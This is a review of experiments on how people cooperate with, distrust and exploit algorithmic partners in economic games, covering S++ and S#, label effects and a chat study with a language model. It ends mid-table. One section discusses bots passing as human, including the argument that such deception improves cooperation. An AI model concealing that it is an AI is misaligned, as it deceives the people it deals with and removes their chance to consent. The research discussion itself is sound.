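# How people cooperate with and exploit AI partners: experiments from the Center for Humans and Machines and related groups

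## The research groups, the games and the question

Researchers in human–machine cooperation study what people do when they and a computer program can both gain by working together, but the person could gain more by taking advantage of the program. Their experiments use economic games in which two players each choose one of a few options. The players' choices together determine how many points each earns, and the experimenters convert the points into money. Behavioural scientists have long run such games between people, so researchers can replace one player with a program and compare how participants treat a person and a machine under the same rules.

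The games can represent ordinary situations. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) starts with a driver in heavy traffic who sees a car waiting to join from a side road. The driver can let it in, or keep going and leave that to someone behind. Would the driver choose differently if the waiting car were driving itself, with nobody inside?

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma recurs throughout this research. In Karpus and colleagues' version, two players choose at the same time, without contact. Each can cooperate, which benefits both players, or defect, which benefits the defector at the other's expense. Each point was worth two US cents. The table gives the participant's points first and the partner's second.

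| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| **Participant defects** | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

If the partner cooperates, the participant earns 70 points by cooperating and 100 by defecting. If the partner defects, the participant earns nothing by cooperating and 30 points by defecting. Defecting earns 30 points more in either case, so the participant doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. Game theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating.

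The partner faces the same payoffs and can reason the same way. If both players defect as a result, each gets 30 points (60 cents) instead of the 70 points ($1.40) each would have earned if both had cooperated. Neither can improve this result alone, because a player who switches to cooperating while the other keeps defecting drops from 30 points to zero.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the required order, from highest to lowest, as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Many experimenters also require that two cooperators together earn more than a cooperator and a defector, which is true here (140 points against 100). Otherwise, a pair could do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

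Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, point to extensive evidence that many people cooperate even in a single anonymous encounter where defecting would earn them more. The comparison with machines depends on this cooperation, because if everybody defected against other people, nobody could cooperate less with a program.

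### One-shot and repeated games

In a one-shot game, two partners meet once, so reputation and retaliation play no part. In a repeated game, they play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier choices. This difference has made results hard to interpret from the start. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with these incentives a hundred times in a row, and the players did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash commented that this left open whether defecting would be the rational choice in a single play.

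Repeating the game changes the payoff calculation because a partner can punish defection. Tit-for-tat, for example, is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won Robert Axelrod's tournament of computer programs in the 1980s (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*). With the payoffs above, a participant who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 100 points in the first round and 30 in every later round, while one who always cooperates earns 70 each round. After two rounds, the cooperator is ahead by 140 points to 130.

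If both players know which round is the last, they again have reason to defect in that round, because nobody can retaliate afterward. Players who foresee this have less reason to cooperate in the round before. Experimenters can avoid this problem by letting chance end the game. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) set the probability of another round at 0.8 each time, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Over five rounds, with the payoffs in the table, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner would earn 350 points, and always defecting would earn 220.

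Even a thoroughly selfish participant may cooperate in a repeated game, so people who cooperate with a program over many rounds may care about treating it fairly, or they may have noticed that it retaliates. Gächter and colleagues add that the incentive to defect changes during a repeated game, since a defection in the first round has consequences that a defection in the last does not. Karpus and colleagues chose one-shot games to exclude such considerations.

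Repeated games can't replace single-move games, but few working relationships resemble a single anonymous move. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) had to use repeated games because they wanted to build an algorithm that could cooperate with people over the long term.

Several of the experiments also use Chicken, a game in which mutual cooperation again pays both players well and defecting against a cooperator pays the defector even more. But mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player who expects the partner to defect does better by cooperating.

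### Distrust and exploitation

A participant may defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma out of fear that the partner will defect and leave them with nothing, or because they expect the partner to cooperate and prefer 100 points to 70. Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001) call these motives "fear" and "greed" in *Cooperation in PD Games*. Gächter and colleagues call them risk and temptation, and measure each as a difference between payoffs. Risk is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, and temptation is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating. In the game above, both are 30 points, so the payoffs do not favour either motive.

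Beliefs about the partner make no difference to someone who cares only about money, because defecting earns 30 more points whatever the partner does. They matter to people who would willingly give up 30 points as their half of a fair exchange but refuse to be the only one who gives something up. Karpus and colleagues say that trust in the partner is necessary for cooperation but often not sufficient. Someone may defect because they are sure that the partner will cooperate.

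Applied to machines, this yields two rival explanations for any shortfall in cooperation.

According to the distrust explanation, people expect an AI to cooperate less than a person would, so they protect themselves. This explanation had some support before anyone tested it in these games. In earlier studies, people were wary of forecasting algorithms even after seeing them outperform human judgement.

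The exploitation explanation is that people expect as much cooperation from an AI as from a person but are more willing to take advantage of it. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation. They reason that much of what restrains people with one another, such as guilt or the prospect of an angry look from another driver, may have less effect when the partner is a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe the same possibility in terms of unequal obligations, where people may count on a machine's cooperation but feel less obliged to return it.

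Both explanations could be true, of different people or even of the same person, but they would call for different remedies. A long public record of reliable cooperation by machines ought to reassure people who distrust them, but it would also encourage people inclined to exploit them.

Distrust and exploitation both lead to defection, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart from the choice alone. Karpus and colleagues therefore also asked participants to predict what their partner would do. If participants defect because they distrust AI, they should predict less cooperation from an AI than from a human. If they defect to exploit it, their predictions should be similar for both, but those who expect cooperation should defect more often against an AI than against a human.

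Chicken provides a further check because expecting a partner to defect is a reason to cooperate. In the version Karpus and colleagues used, defecting earns 30 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 20 points less if the partner defects. A player who cares only about money therefore does better by defecting only when the chance that the partner will cooperate is above 40 percent. If such a player distrusted an AI, they would have more reason to cooperate with it, so this distrust would be a poor explanation for any drop in cooperation in Chicken.

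### The machine penalty

The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. If, hypothetically, 60% of participants cooperate when they believe their partner is a person and 45% when they believe it is a program, the penalty is 15 percentage points. Anwar and Georgalos credit the term to a 2024 review by Jean-François Bonnefon, Iyad Rahwan and Azim Shariff.

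The words "take to be" matter in that definition because programs and people may play quite differently. In a repeated game, someone who cooperates less with a program may simply be reacting to its moves. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers can vary the partner's stated identity (what they tell participants about the partner) separately from who or what is actually playing. That can involve telling some participants something false. An experiment that hides the partner's identity altogether can show how well an algorithm draws people into cooperation, but it cannot measure the penalty, because participants have no label to react to.

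The penalty also doesn't show why people cooperate less with machines or how much they cooperate overall. Distrust and exploitation could each produce a penalty of the same size, and the penalty could be zero even if people rarely cooperated with either humans or machines.

### Who did the work

Only part of this line of research comes from the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin.

Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, founded the Center in 2019 at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The institute's April announcement, *New Director* (2019), describes a research programme on how individuals and societies deal with algorithms. Rahwan had run a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the previous four years. According to MIT's *Iyad Rahwan* page, he kept his post there until June 2020, so his papers from that period could list both institutions.

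The 2018 paper by Crandall and colleagues, which introduced an algorithm designed to cooperate with people, is older than the Center. The team posted a preprint, *Cooperating with Machines*, in 2017, two years before the Berlin announcement. Jacob Crandall worked at Brigham Young University in Utah, Rahwan at MIT and Bonnefon at the Toulouse School of Economics. Other team members were at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, where Rahwan had taught earlier.

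The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's web page for the Center, *Humans and Machines*, nevertheless lists the paper among the Center's "canonical papers". Also listed is the Moral Machine experiment on the ethics of driverless cars, which also dates from Rahwan's years at MIT. The list seems to reflect Rahwan's career more than the output of the Center he directs.

Two of the later studies do list the Center as an affiliation. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, November 2019) reported an experiment on what happens when a program discloses that it is a program. Bonnefon and Rahwan both gave the Center as an affiliation, Rahwan alongside MIT. The remaining authors were at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, New York University's campus there, and Brigham Young University, where Crandall still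 worked. The team was largely the same as in 2018, though two of its members had a new affiliation.

Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis examined whether people treat a machine differently depending on who receives the money it earns. Their study is more closely tied to the Center, as they list only the Center and the University of Würzburg as their affiliations.

The 2021 exploitation study came from a different group. Jurgis Karpus, Ophelia Deroy and their co-authors worked at LMU Munich, several of them in its philosophy faculty. One author, Bahador Bahrami, also held a position at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which may have caused some of the confusion about the study's origin, but he was in its Centre for Adaptive Rationality, not Rahwan's Center. Anwar and Georgalos, whose participants played against a chatbot built on a large language model, work at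 the universities of Winchester and Lancaster and have no affiliation with either group.

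## An algorithm built to cooperate with people

Crandall and colleagues set out to build an algorithm that could play a repeated game with a stranger and reach an arrangement that gave both players high payoffs. It had to work in many kinds of game, including ones its designers had not foreseen, and with partners of all kinds, including some who would exploit it if they could. It also had to learn within a few rounds, because no volunteer would play the thousands of rounds that many learning algorithms need.

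### The contest of algorithms

The team first checked whether an existing algorithm could do this. They took 25 from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science and ran them against one another in every type of game with two players and two moves each. There are 144 such types if each player ranks the four possible outcomes from worst to best without ties. (Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations, but every game appears four times among them because swapping the names of a player's two moves changes nothing.)

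Games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds, and the team ranked the algorithms on six measures at each length. Three were an algorithm's average payoff over all games and partners, the share of partners against which it earned more than any other algorithm did, and its worst relative result. The other three tested how well it coped with a changing field of competitors, in a simulation of 10,000 generations where successful algorithms became more common and in two elimination tournaments.

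An algorithm called S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. The table compares it with some of the other algorithms.

| Algorithm | Mean rank | Best and worst rank | Rank by average payoff at 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 1, 20 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 15.3 | 8, 23 | 11, 14, 22 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 6, 25 | 19, 23, 11 |
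| Win-stay, lose-shift | 17.6 | 9, 25 | 9, 17, 24 |
| Random play | 24.4 | 23, 25 | 24, 25, 25 |

Generous tit-for-tat is a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after a partner defects. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Both succeed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but neither did well across the full set of games, and both fell further behind as the games grew longer, because they do not adapt effectively to their partner.

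Exp3 belongs to a family of algorithms that minimise regret, an idea central to the best poker programs. Regret is the gap between what a player earned and what it would have earned by sticking to its best available strategy, assuming that its partner would have made the same moves. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) showed how this assumption can mislead in a Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation gave each player 0.6, mutual defection gave each 0.2, and defecting alone gave the defector 1. Over 20 rounds, always cooperating earns 0.6 per round and always defecting earns 0.24. Yet a player that always defects has no regret, while one that always cooperates has high regret, because the calculation assumes it could have earned 1 per round by defecting, when tit-for-tat would in fact have stopped cooperating.

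The contest is limited evidence because Crandall, the lead author, had designed the winner, and each algorithm played only with others from the same field of 25. The ranking also doesn't show how large the winning margin was.

### How S++ chooses a strategy

S++ is an expert algorithm, meaning it holds a set of strategies, called experts, and follows one at a time. It computes most of these strategies from the payoffs before play begins, by working out which deals the two players could make.

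S++ finds possible deals by searching for the outcome with the highest weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, then repeating the search with different weights. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. With equal weights, S++ finds mutual cooperation. With 90% of the weight on its own payoff, it finds the outcome in which it defects alone. It also considers alternating between two outcomes. For example, if the players alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which the same player always defects alone, that player averages 4 points per round and the other averages 1.5.

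S++ keeps five deals that range from fair to lopsided. Each supplies two experts:

- A follower keeps to its side of the deal and never punishes.
- A trigger strategy offers the same deal but punishes a partner who breaks it, until the partner has earned less than it would have by keeping to the deal.

Suppose the deal is mutual cooperation and the partner defects, earning 5 points instead of 3. If both players defect in the next round, the partner's total reaches 6, the same as it would have earned from two rounds of cooperation. A second round of punishment leaves the partner with 7 points instead of 9, and the trigger strategy can then return to cooperating.

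The version that played against people had 13 experts. Besides the ten built from deals, they included a safe strategy, which secures the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the partner does, and a simple learner, which uses the partner's past behaviour to work out which moves earn the highest payoff. Against someone who always cooperates, the learner soon settles on always defecting.

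S++ chooses among the experts using an aspiration level, its running estimate of the payoff per round that it can achieve. It calculates each expert's potential, the highest payoff per round that the expert could be expected to bring, and drops every expert whose potential is below the aspiration level. It then selects one of the rest. It tends to keep that expert if the expert's payoffs meet the aspiration level, and otherwise may switch to another.

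After following an expert for m rounds, S++ updates its aspiration level:

α(t+m) = λ^m α(t) + (1 − λ^m) R

Here R is the average payoff over those m rounds, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the old level keeps. Suppose α is 3, λ is 0.9 (an illustrative value) and both players defect for two rounds, so that R is 1. The new level is 0.81 × 3 + 0.19 × 1, or 2.62. An expert that could yield at most 2.5 points per round would still be excluded. Two more rounds of mutual defection would lower α to 2.31 and bring that expert back into consideration.

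The same formula helps keep cooperation going once it starts. If α is 2.62 and both players cooperate, payoffs of 3 raise α towards 3 but never past it, so the cooperating expert continues to meet that level. Many other algorithms keep trying alternatives at random, which can end profitable cooperation.

When two copies of S++ play Chicken, each first tries to bully the other by holding out for the deal that favours itself, and they move to fair deals only when this fails. S++ keeps bullying a weaker learning algorithm because this works, but it accepts the worse share when its partner will not give way.

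### S++ meets people

Crandall and colleagues then paired S++ with people in four games. Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, it isn't always obvious which moves count as cooperation, so they used a general definition, the Nash bargaining solution. This is the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains, where a player's gain is their payoff minus what they could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can guarantee 1 point by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. If the players take turns defecting while the other cooperates, each averages 2.5 points, and the product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

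By this measure, S++ and its human partners cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not consistently cooperate with one another either.

Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues had already published the details of this study in *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014). Its 58 participants were almost all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from one campus. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and two games with three moves per player, each for 50 to 57 rounds, without knowing when the game would end or whether their partner was a person. They earned between $5 and $15, depending on their points. S++ earned payoffs about as high as people's when the partner was a person, and higher than people's when the partner was another copy of S++. The 2014 paper therefore presented the results as evidence that AI was catching up with people, while the 2018 paper treated the study's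 low cooperation as a problem to solve.

### Adding cheap talk

People cooperate more in repeated games when they can exchange messages, even though the messages aren't binding. Most learning algorithms can't produce intelligible messages about what they are doing, because their internal workings are numbers that don't correspond to any plan a person would recognise. The behaviour of S++ is easier to put into words because at any moment it is following an expert with a definite plan, such as "cooperate, and punish if the partner doesn't".

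Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, tested which kind of message mattered. They used an extension of S++ in two games that required several moves per round, a maze with the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players shared out a set of blocks. One version of the algorithm was silent, one commented on what had happened with praise or insults, and one also announced its plans. In the maze, 5 of 12 participants (42%) reached steady cooperation with the silent version. Comments alone made almost no difference, but adding plans raised the share to about 80%. In the block game, 9 of 12 participants reached the most profitable arrangement, taking turns at getting the best set of blocks.

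This early version sent messages but ignored people's replies, which S# (pronounced "S sharp") takes into account. Each of S#'s experts has a small set of rules that link events in the game to messages. A trigger strategy, for example, opens by proposing a deal and threatening to punish any breach. It then sends praise when the partner complies and complaints when they don't. If the partner has profited from a defection, S# announces the punishment, sends gloating messages while carrying it out, then declares forgiveness and proposes the deal again. In the 2015 version, the gloating phrases included "In your face!" The rules refer to fairness, punishment and forgiveness rather than the details of one game, so they work in other games with little change.

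When choosing an expert, S# also considers only those that fit the partner's last proposal and whose potential meets the aspiration level. If no expert meets both conditions, it ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would.

A partner could exploit this by proposing mutual cooperation before every round and then defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, S# would accept the proposal whenever α was 3 or lower. To limit the damage, S# responds to proposals less often the more the partner breaks them. It also stops sending messages when the partner repeatedly ignores S#'s proposals.

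Crandall and colleagues report 220 participants and 472 games across three user studies. The participants appear to be the 58 people who played against S++ without talk, the 96 in the 2015 experiments and 66 in a final study, so only the final study tested S# in full.

The 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game, in which both players do best by taking turns getting the larger payoff. They played through a computer that hid their partner's identity. In some conditions, each player could send messages before every round, and Crandall and colleagues limited people to the same 19 messages available to S#.

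Neither two people nor a person and S# cooperated often without messages. Messages doubled mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair. Pairs of S# cooperated the most, and even without messages they cooperated as often as pairs of people who could exchange them.

S# sent significantly more threats and hostile messages than people did, and it sent less praise. Participants still rated S# and human partners similarly for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of messages. The researchers found no difference in how often participants thought each was human.

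### Loyalty, honesty and retaliation

Crandall and colleagues attribute the advantage of S# pairs to loyalty and honesty, which people often lacked. After a few rounds of mutual cooperation, S# seldom defected, but many people did and nearly always lost money as a result. S# also draws its messages from the plan it is following, so it usually does what it has proposed, while a sizeable share of participants broke some of their promises. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg found a similar pattern among people playing a repeated game where moves sometimes went wrong by accident. Most messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally.

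The team estimated that if every participant had been loyal and honest, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#. This estimate holds all other behaviour fixed, but a player who stopped breaking promises would probably also change how the partner played. The estimate is therefore more useful as evidence that loyalty and honesty matter than as a forecast of how often people would cooperate.

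S#'s loyalty and honesty would leave it open to exploitation if it did not also retaliate. In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) compared it with a more lenient algorithm that used the same experts but chose among them differently. (This Rahwan is Talal Rahwan, not Iyad.) Ninety-six people in Abu Dhabi each played four 50-round games without being told whether their partners were human. When a participant exploited S#, it defected immediately afterwards 76% of the time, compared with 27% for the lenient algorithm. Participants earned more from the lenient algorithm, and S# earned more from participants than the lenient algorithm did, as long as both could talk.

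These participants weren't told that their partner was a machine, and many took advantage of a partner who let them. S# got people to cooperate partly by making exploitation unprofitable, so its success doesn't show that people would cooperate with a machine they could exploit safely.

The same experiment varied the wording of the messages. Polite and emotionless versions did about equally well. The rude version lost S# some goodwill, but the silent version got even less cooperation and lower payoffs. As in the 2015 study, communicating plans mattered more than being polite. In a second experiment, with 48 people in Utah, the researchers removed S#'s ability to state plans and understand proposals, and the polite version then had no statistically detectable advantage over silence.

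### How general is the cooperation?

Crandall and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their 2018 paper that "general human–machine cooperation is achievable". Most of their evidence for generality comes from games between machines. S++ faced other algorithms in all 144 types of game, but people played with versions of S# in only five games. The researchers chose those five to represent different kinds of conflict, which they say gives them "some confidence" that the results will generalise. They leave games with more than two players, hidden information or changing payoffs to later work.

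The success also depends on exchanging messages. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study of how machines might win cooperation without words, notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot send messages. The fixed list also made talking easier, because S# never had to interpret a sentence its designers had not written. In the 2018 experiments in Abu Dhabi and Utah, participants could write anything except details about who they were, but S# still chose from prepared phrases. People could converse freely with a language model only in later experiments.

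No algorithm can do as well with every possible partner as a player who already knows the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give a simple example with two possible partners. With the first, a player earns 2 points per round by always choosing A, but only 1 point per round in the long run after choosing B even once. With the second, A and B are swapped. A newcomer who can't tell the partners apart has to guess in the first round, and can expect 1.5 points per round at best, while an informed player would get 2. Loftin and Oliehoek also prove that a limit remains even when partners eventually forgive early mistakes, because a partner can keep lengthening the time that a newcomer must stick to one strategy before that strategy's true payoff becomes clear.

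The proof covers every possible partner, including very strange ones, so it doesn't contradict good results with ordinary people. The example suggests why talking helps, since one honest message before the first round would remove the need to guess.

The claim that S# matches human cooperation also rests on small samples. The final study compared speed and loyalty using 36 pairings for each condition involving people, an average of 12 per game, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for human partners or for S#. Suppose, hypothetically, that the share of cooperative rounds varied across pairs with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, as it might if some pairs cooperated almost always and others hardly at all. A comparison of 36 pairs with 36 others would then have a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction. The doubling of cooperation with cheap talk is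 a much larger effect, so it is easier to trust.

The last study hid the partner's identity, so it cannot show how S# would fare with people who knew it was a machine. The 2015 study by Oudah and colleagues provides some evidence on this. A small humanoid robot sat in front of participants and spoke the algorithm's messages, and people cooperated with it at high rates even though they could see it was a robot. But the study had no comparison group in which people received the same messages and moves from a partner they believed was human, so it cannot show whether seeing that the partner was a robot reduced cooperation.

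## Repeated games in which players are told what their partner is

When people cooperate less with a machine over many rounds, the cause may be their attitude to machines or the way that machine plays. A program that retaliates too harshly would lose cooperation whatever players were told about it. Small differences can also grow because each player reacts to the other's last move, so one early defection can set off a long run of defections.

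### Separating the partner from the label

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues separated the two explanations in an experiment with 698 people from the United States and Canada, recruited online in the winter of 2017–18. Each participant played a Prisoner's Dilemma for at least 50 rounds with one partner. The partner was either another participant or S++, the strategy-switching algorithm described above, which sent no messages here. The researchers told roughly half the participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the rest the opposite.

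| | Participants told "human" | Participants told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was a person** | 170 | 180 |
| **Partner was S++** | 160 | 188 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of how the partner played, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the label.

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with people. The gap grew over the course of the game because cooperation between people declined, while S++ kept its partners' cooperation roughly steady.

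In round 1, participants' cooperation did not differ significantly between partners labelled as bots and partners labelled as humans. In rounds 2 and 3, participants were significantly less likely to cooperate with a partner labelled as a bot than with one labelled as a human who had made the same moves. In round 2, the partner's first move had about twice as much influence as the label.

Disclosure lowered cooperation with S++ by about ten percentage points. Given the 46% average, that implies roughly 51% when it passed as human and 41% when participants knew what it was. At first, a disclosed S++ did worse than a person whose partner knew they were human. It drew level late in the game only because cooperation between people had fallen. Yasseri and colleagues accurately write that disclosure "removed this advantage", though cooperation with disclosed bots held steady at a mediocre level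 rather than collapsing.

Part of the ten points may come from S++ itself. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The level fell with human partners, and fell further with those who knew they were playing a bot, which made S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. False labels rule out differences in play unrelated to the label, but not those the label causes.

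The researchers truthfully told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and added that, according to the data, people tend to do better when they treat it like a person. These participants behaved much like those who were told about the bot but given no advice.

### Should bots be allowed to hide what they are?

The experiment appeared during a public argument about Google Duplex, a voice assistant demonstrated in 2018 that booked appointments by phone and imitated human hesitations. Critics called it deceitful. The experiment raises the question of whether some bots should be allowed to pass as human if disclosure makes cooperation worse.

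Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with bots should decide whether the bots may pass as human, because anything else would violate those people's autonomy and dignity. People who value efficient cooperation enough might accept the deception. But a bot can't ask permission, since asking would reveal that it is a bot, so people would have to consent beforehand through a general policy. The researchers compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, where the jury gives up information to choose better.

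They also point out that the comparison fails in one respect, because blind auditions make hiring both fairer and more efficient, whereas a hidden bot may gain efficiency at the expense of respect for the person it deceives. Another weakness of advance consent is that a policy accepted by most people would also deceive those who voted against it, and they would have no chance to refuse when it mattered to them.

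el-Showk (2019), in *Human bias burdens bots*, reports two reactions. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute who took no part in the study, hoped for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Talal Rahwan, who led the study, declined to take an ethical position but doubted that a blanket policy would suit every objective.

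It is uncertain how much disclosing that a partner is a bot affects efficiency outside the laboratory. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* suggests that help desks run by bots might help callers faster if the bots passed as human. But callers have little to gain by exploiting a help desk, so the Prisoner's Dilemma is a loose model for that case. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues mention that disclosure could make it easier to give negative feedback, because people may find this less awkward with a bot.

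In later work from the Center for Humans and Machines, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues found that telling players which partners are bots can even help the bots eventually. In their game, a "selector" received 10 points and could keep them or invest them with one of two candidates. The researchers tripled any investment, and the chosen candidate returned however much of the 30 points they had decided on beforehand. Some candidates were bots running on the language model GPT-4o. In the first study, bots returned about 19 points on average, and people in the same groups returned about 11.

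When the researchers hid which candidates were bots, selectors did not favour the bots. They underestimated what bots would return and came to expect too much from people, apparently because they attributed the bots' generosity to people. When the researchers labelled the candidates, selectors avoided the bots at first but learned to prefer them with experience. A longer version of the work, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), reports the same initial avoidance and later preference across three experiments with 975 people.

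Two differences may explain why labels helped these bots and hurt S++. First, selectors met new candidates every round, so a label let them apply what they had learned from one bot to the next. A participant with one partner for 50 rounds could learn about that partner without a label. Second, selectors benefited from choosing a generous bot, so they only had to overcome their distrust. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, learning that a bot is generous may encourage someone to exploit it.

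### Groups in which every partner is supposedly a machine

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) put 1,988 people into groups of four. They told most participants either that their three partners were all human or that all three were machines, meaning "computer programs that make decisions". Everyone actually played with people, so any difference between these conditions could not be due to how a program played.

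The groups played a public goods game, which extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to several players. In each round, every player received 20 units, worth ten cents in total, and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four players. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 units, or 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit they put in. If one player keeps all 20 units while the other three contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others get 24 each.

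Participants played 20 rounds but had been told there could be up to 40, so they did not treat the twentieth as the last. The researchers varied what players could see and do after each round. A reward cost the giver 4 units and added 12 to the recipient's earnings, while a punishment cost 4 and subtracted 12. The gap in the table is how much more people contributed per round when they believed their partners were human.

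| What players could see and do | Participants | Gap in units (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| See the group total only | 684 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 328 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward | 328 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 324 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and do either | 324 | −1.5 to 2.3 |

The midpoint of the first interval is 3.2 units, or 16% of what a player could contribute. Allowing only rewards or only punishments raised contributions in both kinds of group, but the gap remained. When players could use both rewards and punishments, the researchers no longer detected a gap.

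The gap closed mainly because people who thought they were playing with machines contributed more, but those who thought they were playing with humans also contributed less. Having both tools rather than just one raised contributions by 1.8 units in the first group and lowered them by 1 unit in the second, though the drop could be due to chance. If these estimates are right, the drop accounts for about a third of the narrowing.

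Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how players reacted to rewards. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three from supposed humans kept their contributions steady, while those who received as many from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing whether the rewards would continue. This apparent testing stopped when punishment was also possible. Players used only 2–4% of their opportunities to punish, so on this account the possibility of punishment was enough to stop the testing.

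The researchers call this explanation exploratory because they formed it after seeing the data. They also recruited for different conditions on different days, and the first condition finished three months before the others began. Differences between conditions could therefore partly reflect differences in who took part at each time.

The gap also reflects how group members affected each other, not only each person's own reluctance to contribute. In the supposed machine groups, all four members falsely believed the others were machines. If one contributed less, the others saw a smaller pot and had a reason to cut back too.

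### One AI among people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reported no label effect in a similar game. The 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI. Each player had 100 tokens per round, the multiplier was 1.5, and players saw only the group's total. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two conditions, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. The researchers had predicted lower contributions with the AI label.

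Participants' contributions depended on what they and the rest of the group had contributed in the previous round. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that people responded to the group's behaviour rather than to the label.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is stronger than for the first. The researchers assigned the label at random, but they controlled only one player's behaviour. Some bots always contributed everything, some contributed nothing and some matched the group's previous average. Participants contributed almost the same amount with all three types. The link with the group's past behaviour is therefore mostly a correlation. The main analysis also doesn't account for participants in the same group influencing one another, so the margin of error is probably wider than reported.

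Makovi's participants believed that all their partners were machines, while Mutzner's had at most one AI among three partners. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the human majority protected cooperation, or that people couldn't react to the AI because they saw only totals. The second explanation can't be the whole one, because Makovi and colleagues found a gap even when players saw only the total. They also told some groups that just one or two partners were machines, and those groups contributed as much as groups that believed everyone was human, which favours the first explanation.

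But a human majority doesn't protect an AI in every setting. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in threes for ten rounds over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. All the players were people, but the researchers presented some to their opponents as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less per round than players presented as human. The gap was nearly twice as large in groups with two supposed humans as in groups with two supposed AIs (22 pence per round against 12). It was about the same size whether the researchers described the AI as independent or as acting for a person.

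These results may differ because the games have different rules. In a public goods game, a player can't give less to the AI without also giving less to the people in the group. In bargaining, a player can offer one opponent less than the other. When players presented as human faced one human and one AI, they offered the human 3.3 points on average and the AI 2.4. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

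### Talking with a language model

Players in these public goods games could not talk, and in 2018 S# had matched human cooperation only with cheap talk. Anwar and Georgalos tested free conversation with GPT-5.2, a language model, with 234 participants at two British universities. Each participant played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and knew whether the partner was an AI or another participant.

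| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 72 | 84% |
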